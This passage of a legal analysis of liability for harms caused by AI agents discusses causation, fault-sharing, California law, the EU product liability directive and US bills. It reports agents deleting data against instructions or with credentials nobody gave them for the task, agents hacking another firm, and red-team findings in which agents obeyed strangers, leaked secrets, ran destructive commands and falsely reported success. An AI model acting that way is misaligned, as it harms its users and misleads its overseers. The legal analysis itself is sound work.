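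Ramakrishnan also thinks plaintiffs will struggle to find experts. Many people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that make them and may still own shares. Independent testing groups depend on the same companies for access. Experts in ordinary software, who could testify about a confirmation gate, should be much easier to find. The difficulty of finding experts therefore supports the proposal more strongly when the complaint is about the model.

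Under Ramakrishnan's approach, a plaintiff has to prove the malfunction before she gets any help with her case. Hiller and Sewell's *Presumptions of AI Malfunction* goes further, proposing that courts presume a malfunction in some uses of AI unless the defendant rebuts it.

### Three cases

Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's data after he had told it to change nothing. Both proposals favour him. A customer who has read that an agent can make mistakes still expects it to respect a freeze, so the agent malfunctioned under Geistfeld's test. A franker warning that the agent sometimes disregards instructions might have helped Replit's defence. But Geistfeld's test allows for warnings about *inherent* dangers, and Replit's quick separation of test and live databases suggests that this danger was avoidable. If Lemkin argued that the danger was avoidable, however, he would again have to prove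 a safer design. Under Ramakrishnan's second definition, his instruction made the expectation concrete, and he would reach the jury without that proof.

The developer who lost 48,218 files had also given an explicit instruction, but Claude Code misidentified some folders. A person who made that mistake would not have committed a crime, so only the definition based on expectations would help the developer.

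Ramakrishnan's proposal is more useful than Geistfeld's test when an agent enters another firm's system, as in the Hugging Face attack. He discusses a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database and damages nothing, but forces the company to spend heavily on investigation and protection. A person who did this could be violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, so the behaviour fits his first definition. Tort law currently gives no remedy for such an intrusion, so the firm would still lose unless a court also recognized the kind of new duty he proposes. Geistfeld's test shares the consumer-expectation test's usual difficulty with bystanders, because the firm never received a warning.

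Finally, suppose a coding agent writes an invoicing program that rounds amounts the wrong way, and a shop undercharges for a month. If the developer's stated goal was correct code, the intent-based definition would make every bug a malfunction, which is the most extreme form of the perfection tax. Neither proposal would have that result, because informed customers expect bugs, and a rounding error is neither a crime nor a breach of a concrete safety expectation. The shop would have to prove a defect or carelessness in the ordinary way. The answer might change if the agent had removed a password check that the customer had told it to keep.

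### What each proposal would cost

Both writers hold that harm alone does not prove a malfunction, and neither would require a plaintiff with a clear case to propose an alternative design. They differ over what should follow in such a case. Under Geistfeld's rule, the maker is liable for a malfunction however careful it was. The drawback is that the rule relies heavily on warnings, which makers write themselves and which the people an agent harms may never see. Courts would have to decide which warnings are adequate and which dangers are inherent, and those disputes could cost as much as a dispute over design.

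Ramakrishnan's rule would send more cases to juries, including some against developers who had done nothing wrong, many of whom would pay to settle. It would also require judges to compare software with a human wrongdoer, although many crimes depend on a state of mind that nobody knows how to establish in a model. He also concedes that plaintiffs who can win without investigating a developer's safety decisions have less reason to uncover and publicize them. He doubts the effect would be large, because evidence of bad conduct increases damages. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, has, for example, accused OpenAI of rushing the product out over the objections of its safety researchers.

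A developer could still win under Ramakrishnan's rule by persuading the jury that it had tested and monitored the model properly. If a careful developer's agent deleted a database against instructions, the developer would have to pay for the loss under Geistfeld's rule, but the customer might bear it under Ramakrishnan's.

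## Causation and the division of fault among makers, users and attackers

To hold the maker of a defective agent liable, a plaintiff must usually prove but-for causation, meaning that the harm would probably not have occurred without the defect. California jurors decide whether the design was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, but a claim based on a missing safeguard normally fails that test too if the safeguard would have made no difference.

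### Would the gate have saved the database?

To prove causation for a missing confirmation gate, PocketOS would have to show that the gate would have paused the deletion command and that the user would then have refused it. An expert can test the gate by running the logged command through it, but predicting the user's answer is harder. When Anthropic's researchers showed testers a dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. At that rate, even if the gate was certain to appear, PocketOS would have had about a one-in-seven chance of keeping its data, and it must show that the chance was better than even.

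On the earlier hypothetical figures, even a gate that caught so few errors was well worth its cost, so an agent without it would fail the risk-utility test. Oddly, the maker of that defective agent would still owe nobody anything, because a customer who could rely only on the average could never prove that the gate would have saved her own data.

PocketOS could strengthen its case with evidence about its own user, who, unlike the testers, had live data at stake. He could testify that he would never have approved the deletion, although jurors may discount testimony given afterwards about a prompt that never appeared. The session log would be more persuasive, and it would help him more if it showed that he had rejected several commands that afternoon than if it showed that he had approved sixty in a row. PocketOS also chooses which gate to propose, and its best choice would be one that states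 the consequence in plain words.

Cursor's maker might also cite the approval rates of over 90% for everyday prompts. Those rates are weaker evidence than the experiment, and a plaintiff could reply that users stop reading because the maker designed the agent to interrupt them too often. In many states, courts presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning unless the maker shows otherwise. A court could extend that presumption to gates, but a maker could use the 13.6% result to rebut it.

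Causation is easier to prove for safeguards that do not depend on the user. A token limited to managing domains would have blocked the deletion no matter who approved it. A reviewing classifier like Anthropic's, which caught 89% of the commands in the same experiment, would also meet the one-in-two threshold. PocketOS's strongest evidence of causation is against Railway. Crane writes that he notified Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so if the API had imposed the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard, he would almost certainly have reversed the deletion in time. He also says that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do, which is the causal link a warning claim needs.

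*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes a way to award damages when causation is uncertain. When a doctor's carelessness may have changed the outcome, some courts award the patient the value of the lost chance, which is the total harm multiplied by the probability that the doctor caused it. Suppose 1,000 customers each lose $40,000, and a gate the maker left out would have saved 13.6% of them. The maker might pay nothing under the ordinary rule, but under the lost-chance rule it would pay each customer $5,440, or $5.44 million in all, which equals the harm the gate would have prevented. Courts have mostly confined the rule to medical cases, and a California appeals court rejected it even in a medical case, *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). The rule also requires a trustworthy probability, which one experiment with paid testers may not supply.

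### Four parties and one deletion

PocketOS's loss needed contributions from four parties, and each has something to say in its own defence.

| Party | What it could have done | Would that have prevented the loss? | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model developer) | Train the model not to use credentials that nobody gave it for the task | Possibly, since training only makes an action less likely | Cursor's harness ran the command |
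| Cursor's maker (agent maker) | Stop the agent before it used a stray credential | Yes, if the harness refused outright or the user did | The user may have let commands run without asking |
| Railway (hosting provider) | Delay deletions through the API, as it already did in the dashboard | Almost certainly | The request carried a valid token |
| PocketOS (user) | Keep the token out of reach and a recent copy elsewhere | Yes, apart from the time needed to restore the copy | Railway's token screen gave no warning |

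Cursor's maker could not escape liability by blaming Claude. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), the Supreme Court of California held that the maker of a finished product is liable for its defects even if another company supplied the faulty part. Anthropic, as a component supplier, is in a better position. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)* makes a component supplier liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm, or if the supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the finished product and that integration makes the product defective and causes the harm. A company that sells a sound valve is therefore not liable when a customer fits it to the wrong boiler, unless the company helped to design the boiler.

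Claude could not have deleted anything without Cursor's harness, so Anthropic would describe itself as the supplier of a sound component. PocketOS would reply that a model sold for use in agents is defective if it tends to use credentials it happens to find. That would reopen the dispute over whether a trained tendency is a design. PocketOS might instead try to show that Anthropic helped design the harness, but under a comment to section 5, technical advice about a component is not enough by itself. Crane wrote that he would address "model-level responsibility versus integration-level responsibility" separately. A Claude Code customer would not face this problem, because Anthropic makes both the model and the harness.

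Railway did not supply a part of Cursor, and PocketOS chose Railway separately, so PocketOS would have to show that Railway's own product was defective or that Railway was careless. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out any authorized request at once. That is a fair objection to a confirmation prompt, which would leave a script waiting for a person, but a poor one to delayed deletion, which would let the script carry on while the data remained recoverable. Railway would also struggle to say that it had not expected agents to use its API. Crane notes that Railway had promoted a connection for AI agents the day before the deletion. However, the PocketOS agent bypassed that connection, which Abdelwahab says uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools.

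Railway kept off-site disaster backups, and by Cooper's account restoring the data took only 30 minutes. If so, a quicker response from Railway could have spared PocketOS most of the two-day disruption. Crane's post is inconsistent about that response, quoting a public reply from Cooper but later complaining that he had not responded publicly. Cursor's maker would want Railway to pay for the delay. But a defendant usually remains liable when someone else's foreseeable slowness worsens the harm it caused, so both companies might be responsible for it.

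### The cheapest precaution, and who pays

Economists often favour placing liability on whoever could have avoided a loss at the lowest cost. Herbosch argues that this is generally the developer, because it controls the training data, the model's design and the safeguards. He discusses developers and users, but in the PocketOS case the hosting provider, Railway, could probably have prevented the loss most cheaply. It needed only to extend its dashboard's delay to the API, which it did within four days. That change protects all its customers from every agent and from their own mistakes. A backup kept elsewhere would also have been cheap for PocketOS, but every customer would have to arrange one separately. Cursor's gate would protect customers of many hosts, but it would have to recognize each host's commands.

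A court can hold several parties liable for the same loss, not only the one that could have prevented it most cheaply. If either a gate in Cursor or a delay at Railway would alone have saved the data, the absence of each is a but-for cause, and both companies can be liable. The comparison of costs matters more when the jury divides responsibility.

In *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart* (1978), a shopping cart broke and injured a customer's foot. The supermarket had been careless, while the cart's maker was liable only because the cart was defective. The Supreme Court of California let them split the damages in line with the jury's division of fault, 80 percent to the supermarket and 20 percent to the maker. A jury could likewise compare a defect in Cursor with carelessness at Railway.

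Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jury values PocketOS's loss at $100,000 and assigns 40% of the responsibility to Railway, 30% to Cursor's maker, 5% to Anthropic and 25% to PocketOS itself. PocketOS bears its own $25,000. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the other $75,000 from any one defendant. If Cursor's maker pays it all, that company can claim contribution of $40,000 from Railway and $5,000 from Anthropic. Under several liability, Cursor's maker owes only its own $30,000, and PocketOS has to pursue the others for the rest.

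Many states have abolished or restricted joint liability. California abolished it for losses such as pain and suffering but kept it for economic losses, which are the only kind PocketOS had. Contracts can also change how the loss is divided. A company can generally seek contribution only from another company that is liable to the plaintiff. If Railway's terms of service barred PocketOS's claim, Railway might owe Cursor's maker nothing either, and Cursor's maker could end up paying Railway's share. An agent maker may also have its customers promise to cover its losses, though some proposed laws would ban such promises.

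### Misuse and comparative fault

A defendant can argue that the customer misused the product so badly that the claim should fail, or that the customer was careless and should recover less. In California, misuse defeats a design claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and jurors should therefore treat it as the sole cause. Makers must design for ordinary carelessness, but the customer's carelessness can still reduce the damages, even under strict liability, as the Supreme Court of California held in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). The driver in that case died when he was thrown from his car after its door opened in a crash, and the defence had evidence that he was drunk and had used neither his seat belt nor the door lock. In many other states, a plaintiff who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing.

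Turning off approval prompts is foreseeable, since the maker supplies the switch and many customers use it. New York's courts distinguish altering a product from using it as its maker allows. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable because the employer had substantially modified a safe machine. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift whose overhead guard was designed to be removable. A permission setting resembles the removable guard. A customer who rewrote the harness to remove the approval prompts would be closer to the employer in *Robinson*, as would a company that retrained an open model to remove its safety training.

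A coding agent's designers should also expect developers to keep tokens on their computers. PocketOS's decision to leave one in a file was therefore foreseeable, and at most it reduces the damages PocketOS can recover. The reduction should be small if jurors accept that nothing on Railway's screen indicated what the token could do.

The lack of a recent backup may reduce PocketOS's damages more. Its latest copy was three months old, and Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane says that sentence was buried and that Railway marketed the backups as a way to keep data safe. Like the unused seat belt in *Daly*, the lack of a recent copy made the consequences worse but did not cause the accident.

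Warnings matter most when the customer understood them. Herbosch argues that users' responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed choice, and gives the example of a doctor who relies on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate. Cursor's maker would therefore ask what Crane knew before 24 April. His post lists earlier accidents with Cursor, including one in which a user trying to find duplicate articles lost a dissertation and an operating system. If Crane had read about them beforehand, the jury might increase his company's share of the fault. But the same accidents would show that Cursor's maker had reason to foresee another.

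Yao proposes dividing responsibility by finding where the agent departed from what the user had authorized. He discusses a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly given it broad autonomy to write blog posts and did not review this one. PocketOS had authorized much less. Its agent was given a routine job in staging and departed from it at the latest when it used a token meant for something else. Yao classes unapproved departures of this kind as "autonomous drift", which points towards the product's maker. His method helps separate the user's responsibility from the companies', but it does little to divide a loss among Anthropic, Cursor's maker and Railway.

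### Attackers and foreseeability

Tort law also limits liability to harms of a foreseeable kind, a requirement known as proximate cause. Yao observes that a developer cannot predict the exact steps an agent will take. Other scholars reply that the developer only has to foresee the general type of failure, and Yao accepts that this is enough to establish some duty of care. The general test makes more sense for agents. A maker that knows agents sometimes delete the wrong data should not escape liability because it did not foresee which token in which file would be involved.

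The problem is harder when a criminal causes the harm through prompt injection. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, a third party's deliberate crime usually breaks the chain of causation, unless the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. In 1999 the Third Circuit rejected a claim against makers of the fertilizer used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The product had worked as fertilizer, and the bombers had to mix it with other materials to make it explode. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page, by contrast, doesn't alter the agent, but relies on it to read the page, as it does for every customer, and to follow text that it should treat only as information.

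Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence in *Agents of Chaos* that such attacks are foreseeable. They ran six agents in a live laboratory environment, each on an isolated virtual machine with lasting memory, email, chat and a command line. Two used Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave the agents ordinary requests and tried to break them by impersonating people, planting instructions and wasting the agents' resources.

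The paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and agents sometimes reported success when the system's state showed otherwise. One agent, which had no tool for deleting emails, disabled its whole email program to try to protect a secret. The agents also resisted some of the attacks, and one refused to help fake an email's sender.

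These results show that the failures can happen but don't measure how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one success was enough to prove that a weakness existed. They also gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line and put no limits on their tools. A maker whose product has a sandbox and a gate could argue that the study tested a much less safe system. The maker would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a stranger giving an agent orders, because the experiment was already under way in February 2026 and developers had been publishing their own injection test results that winter.

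Even when an attack is foreseeable, the plaintiff must still prove a defect, and an agent with the best available defences may not have one. But if the defect is a missing limit on what a hijacked agent can do, the attacker's crime is part of the risk that the limit should have addressed. The Missouri court took a similar approach when it let the *Ameer* case against Lyft proceed, even though carjackers had killed the driver.

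An anonymous attacker will not pay, so whether the victim recovers a worthwhile amount can depend on the rule for dividing fault. If jurors assigned 80% of the fault to the attacker and 20% to the agent maker, the victim might recover only a fifth of her damages in a state with several liability. The apportionment part of the *Restatement (Third)* makes a defendant that failed to protect the victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own, but not every state follows this rule.

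### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI alleged to have caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence of other people's comparative fault.

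The section probably changes few results. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), written while the bill was before the legislature, found no case in which the defence had succeeded. It cited Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions but still had to pay a passenger about $812. Business groups worried that the bill would exclude all evidence of how an AI system had behaved. The committee answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and defendants could still rebut them. Senators amended the bill that September to clarify which defences and evidence it allowed.

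The outcome of hard cases will depend on how the defendant phrases its argument. Cursor's maker could argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen an agent searching for a token and using it to delete a volume, but not that the company isn't responsible because the agent deleted the database by itself. Both arguments depend on the same facts, and a judge will have to stop the defendant from using the permitted argument to make the prohibited one. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still warning in September 2026 that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

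LASST's suit over the Hugging Face attack may be an early test. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's argument that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer of the agents. The section removes an excuse, but LASST must still prove the knowledge that the computer-crime statute requires. LASST's allegations are stronger on foreseeability. It says agents had reached the internet by 26 May and taken control of an internal software tool a month later. OpenAI allegedly took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, three days before the agents began attacking Hugging Face.

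The section also applies to customers because it includes the words "or used". If a car-rental business sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS could not argue in its defense that Cursor had acted alone, though it could blame Cursor's maker and Railway for their own failings. Railway did not develop, modify or use the agent that deleted the data, so the section does not stop it from blaming a "rogue customer AI", as Cooper did. Railway would still have to win that argument under the ordinary rules of causation, and it had invited agents to connect to its service.

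## Statutes and bills that set their own test of defect

California's section 1714.46 removes one defense but does not change the state's tests for a design defect. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets its own test for products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive. In the United States, members of Congress and an advocacy group have also drafted tests, which are still proposals.

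The directive takes effect through national legislation, which each member state has until 9 December 2026 to pass. A person who sues a private company has to rely on that legislation, not on the directive. If a state is late, its courts must read the older national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, which may not be far enough to make software a product. Whether the new rules are in force therefore depends on the country.

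### Products and makers under the directive

Article 4 lists software as a product, so the question of whether software is a product, which divided American courts in cases about chatbots and social media apps, does not arise. Software that a company supplies free in the course of business also counts. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. Ramakrishnan makes a similar distinction for openly released models under American law.

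The directive can also apply without a sale. A "manufacturer" includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and a company puts a product into service by first using it in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI's experimental agents fell outside American product liability because OpenAI had not put them on the market. If OpenAI had run the same tests in a European data centre, a court that regarded testing as commercial activity might find that it had put them into service. Hugging Face would still have no claim, because only natural persons can recover.

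Under the directive, a model that an agent maker builds into its product is a component. If the component is defective, both the agent maker and the component's maker are liable. The component's maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect is due to the design of the finished product. Anthropic would make a similar argument in an American court, but under the directive it would have the burden of proof. When the maker is outside the Union, its importer or authorised representative there is also liable.

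### The safety a person is entitled to expect

Article 7 treats a product as defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. The court decides what people are entitled to expect, whether or not law professors or developers have formed any view about agents. The wording also covers people who never chose the product, which avoids the difficulty of applying the American consumer-expectation test to bystanders. A claimant does not have to propose an alternative design, but many will, because a cheap safeguard that rivals already use is good evidence of what people are entitled to expect.

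The court must take all the circumstances into account, and article 7 lists nine. One is the foreseeable effect of other products used with the product, including those connected to it. The maker of a coding agent would therefore have to allow for hosting services that carry out deletions immediately, and the provider of a hosting service would have to allow for agents. Another is any ability the product has to learn or acquire new features after release. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a separately sold tool that screens an agent's commands, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it. This resembles the perfection tax that Geistfeld fears, but the failure is only one of the circumstances, so one missed command would not by itself decide the case.

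A product is not defective merely because a better one exists or appears later. A claimant could not win just by pointing out that another model scored higher on Gray Swan's tracker.

The directive also changes the date as of which a court judges the product. This is normally the date the maker placed it on the market, but if the maker keeps control of the product afterwards, it is the date that control ended. A maker that can supply software updates has control. An agent that runs on its maker's servers and changes every few weeks would therefore be judged as it stood at the time of the accident. The maker also cannot defend itself by proving that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was software within its control or the lack of an update needed for safety.

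The directive is less clear about agents that customers were already using on 8 December. It restarts its ten-year limit on claims when somebody substantially modifies a product, which suggests that a release with new abilities might count as a new product, though a routine patch probably would not.

### Data used for work

Article 6 covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes".

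Suppose William Baude had taught at a European university and no copy of the law notes Claude deleted had survived. He is a natural person who lost data, but he would get nothing because class notes and a syllabus are part of his job. If Claude had deleted family photographs from the same folder, he could claim for those. He might not get much, because the directive covers material losses, such as the cost of recovering the files, and leaves compensation for distress to national law.

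Files used for both work and personal purposes are probably excluded as well. Article 6 excludes property only if the owner uses it "exclusively" for professional purposes, but the clause on data omits that word. A laptop used for both work and family accounts is therefore covered, but an address book used for both apparently is not.

PocketOS's claim under the directive would fail because PocketOS is a company and because its database served a business. The car-rental companies' claims would fail for the same reasons. A traveller who arrived on Saturday to find no record of a booking is a natural person, but a missing entry in another party's business records is not one of the listed kinds of damage. All of them would have to rely on contract or national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

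The directive therefore settles several of the hardest questions about software defects but excludes most of the losses that coding agents are known to have caused. It is better suited to computer-use agents in the home. A person whose loss qualifies has one large advantage over an American customer, because article 15 prevents a maker from limiting or excluding its liability to them through its terms of service.

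### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Articles 9 and 10 make this easier in several ways:

1. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the defendant to present the material in an understandable form.
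2. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence. It does the same if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or that an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused it.
3. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of the defect.
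4. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely.
5. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose that an agent asked to rename some holiday pictures deletes the whole album. The owner could call that an obvious malfunction. An American jury may infer a defect from such an accident, but a European court has to presume one, and the maker must then disprove it. If the maker never built a confirmation gate, the third rule would require it to show that the owner would probably have approved the deletion, instead of requiring her to prove that she would have refused. The maker might cite Anthropic's finding that only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command.

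The presumption in the fourth rule requires proof of likelihood, so it helps a claimant little in countries where she only has to show that something is more likely than not. It helps her more in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a maker that never recorded the session has nothing to hand over. A maker that deleted its logs after the accident, however, would face legal consequences.

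The directive, unlike the law in many American states, does not reduce a maker's liability when a third party helped cause the damage. The victim of a prompt injection could therefore recover in full from the maker of a defective agent, though the victim's own fault can still reduce the award.

### The development-risk defence

A maker is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It is not enough to prove that the maker itself was unaware of it. The relevant period extends past launch for as long as the product remains in the maker's control. If researchers publish a weakness that nobody could have found at launch, the maker can therefore no longer rely on this defense, at least while it can still update the agent.

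The defence is narrower than the American state-of-the-art defence because it depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, not on whether anyone knew how to fix it. A company that sold an agent in February 2026 knew that prompt injection worked, so it could not argue that the weakness was undiscoverable. It could still argue that people were not yet entitled to expect better resistance.

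Member states may deny makers this defence. A state that already does so can continue if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg left the defence out altogether under the 1985 directive. A state can newly remove it only for specific categories of product and only for reasons of public interest.

### The AI LEAD Act

The main American bill on defective AI is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*. The bill treats every AI system as a product and creates a federal right to sue.

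The bill's design-defect clause closely follows section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)*. The claimant must prove that, when the developer sold or distributed the system, a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the system not reasonably safe. The claimant does not need to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not define, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out. A court may also infer a defect from the accident itself, without proof of an alternative design, as under section 3 of the *Restatement*. A system that breaks an applicable safety statute or regulation is automatically defective for the risks that the rule addresses.

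The clause on alternative designs may apply less widely than its drafters intended. The bill gives claimants a claim for careless design and a strict liability claim for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", which is the language of section 402A. The clause refers only to the first claim, so read literally, it requires claimants to propose a safer design only if they allege carelessness. A court might decide that the cross-reference is a mistake, because claimants could otherwise avoid the requirement by relying on strict liability.

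The bill is clearer about trained behaviour, because it defines a system's design to include the choice of training data, the training and testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the product. Ramakrishnan's argument that weights are discovered rather than designed would therefore not defeat a claim under the bill. A tendency to use credentials it happens to find would be part of Claude's design even if nobody at Anthropic had intended it.

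The bill counts financial injury as harm, so PocketOS would not need to show that its database was "other property". But it might not be allowed to sue. The bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, and its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". The section that creates the right to sue, however, lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A company with a financial loss could therefore have to ask a state attorney general to act. If Congress added companies to that list, PocketOS could benefit, because the bill would apply to suits filed after enactment regardless of when the harm occurred.

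A similar state bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, would also make a business that deploys an AI system liable as a developer if the business materially changes the system or intentionally misuses it.

### Human control in the model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template bill for state legislatures. The bill would classify the most capable general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would keep each state's existing tests for defects and add factors for courts to consider.

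The most relevant factors concern human control. The court would consider whether a person had "a genuine capacity" to understand, direct and countermand the model's operations, and so could have prevented the harm. What this requires varies with the model's autonomy:

- If the model works interactively under a person's direction, it should support approval of each action or output.
- If it works under supervision, somebody should be able to monitor it and intervene in real time.
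- If it works autonomously within a limited domain, the developer should have specified its boundaries in advance, and somebody should be able to monitor, update and halt it.

The court would also consider whether operators had enough information to notice a risk, whether they could intervene in time given how fast the model acts and how reversible its actions are, whether their organization gave them real authority to override it, and whether the controls were practicable in realistic conditions. An impractical control does not by itself prevent a finding that the model was defective.

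That last rule addresses the weakness of ordinary approval prompts. An agent maker could not win simply by showing that its product had a prompt if users approve nearly everything after the fiftieth one. A stop button would not have helped PocketOS either, because its database was gone in nine seconds. The list fits poorly with the experimental evidence, though, because it names approval of each action as the appropriate control for interactive models, the kind of control most likely to exhaust the user's attention.

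A larger difficulty is that the factors are for judging whether the *model* is defective, while the gates and sandboxes are in the harness. Cursor's maker could be jointly liable with Anthropic, but only if a court found Claude defective. If Claude was not defective but the harness was carelessly designed, a claimant would have to rely on the state's ordinary law, which the template preserves.

The model bill also requires developers to keep records for at least six years after a model's release, including logs of its behaviour, test results and incident reports. If a developer fails to produce the records for the relevant period, the court may draw an adverse inference on any factor those records would have helped to decide. The claimant does not have to prove that the developer meant to hide anything, which Federal Rule 37(e) would require. Unlike the European rule, the bill's rule also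 covers logs that the developer never made, because the developer had a duty to make them. But the duty falls on the model developer, and in the PocketOS case Cursor's maker might have held the most useful log.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes a companion model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm their models cause, whether or not the models are defective. The loss of one company's bookings would not count as catastrophic harm.

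### Two proposals about agents that harm strangers

Hawley has also sponsored a bill on hacking, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had introduced it, and that is its last reported step. The fullest account of its terms is a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.

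The standard for developers, "should have known", is the language of negligence. When Hawley announced the bill, however, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described it as making firms liable for "reckless design", which normally means that they knew of the risk and ignored it.

Under either standard, the bill would fit the Hugging Face attack far better than product liability does. It does not require a sale, and OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing their ability to do so. The current statute allows civil claims for the cost of responding to an intrusion but bars suits for "the negligent design or manufacture" of software, so Congress would have to make an exception for the developer rule to work in civil cases. The bill would do little for PocketOS, because the agent used the company's own token on the company's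 own account, and a court might not consider that hacking.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House proposal as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026. Targeted News Service gives its title as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm. Existing law serves these third parties worst, including the rental businesses that had never dealt with Cursor's maker. A discussion draft comes before formal introduction, so the CLAIM Act is at an earlier stage than either Senate bill. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

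### Four points of comparison

| | Must the claimant propose an alternative design? | Who has the burden of proof? | Which losses count? | Can a contract shift liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | No | Claimant, helped by presumptions that the maker can rebut | Injury, property damage and loss of non-professional data, for natural persons only | Not against the injured person |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes for careless design, with exceptions; arguably not for strict liability | Claimant | Injury, distress, damage to other property, and financial or reputational loss | A developer cannot require waivers or limit its liability unreasonably |
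| Model bill | Depends on the state | Depends on the state; missing records allow an adverse inference | Depends on the state | No limits on claims, and no indemnities for the model developer |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | No; the standard is reasonable safeguards | Presumably the prosecutor or claimant | Damage or loss from hacking | No reported rule |

For a business that has lost data, the column on losses matters most. The directive makes proof easiest but excludes the business. The AI LEAD Act recognizes financial loss but leaves the claimant with nearly the whole burden that section 2(b) imposes. The model bill would not change the economic loss rule, so a customer in a state like Wisconsin might still be limited to contract claims.

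The U.S. Senate bill and the Future of Life Institute's template treat contract terms on liability differently, which would directly affect PocketOS. The bill prohibits only terms that "unreasonably" limit liability, so Cursor's maker could argue that capping its liability at a year's fees is reasonable for a cheap subscription. The template voids any such limit on claims under it. It also voids promises by other businesses to cover the model developer's losses. The institute says developers routinely use these promises to pass liability to companies less able to test the model.

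### Federal override of state law

American product liability is mostly state law, so a federal statute that displaced state rules could matter more than any new test. The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and would let states give stronger protection. The draft Great American AI Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, goes further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already brought Trahan considerable criticism. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* says many observers thought the draft unlikely to get out of committee or pass the House.

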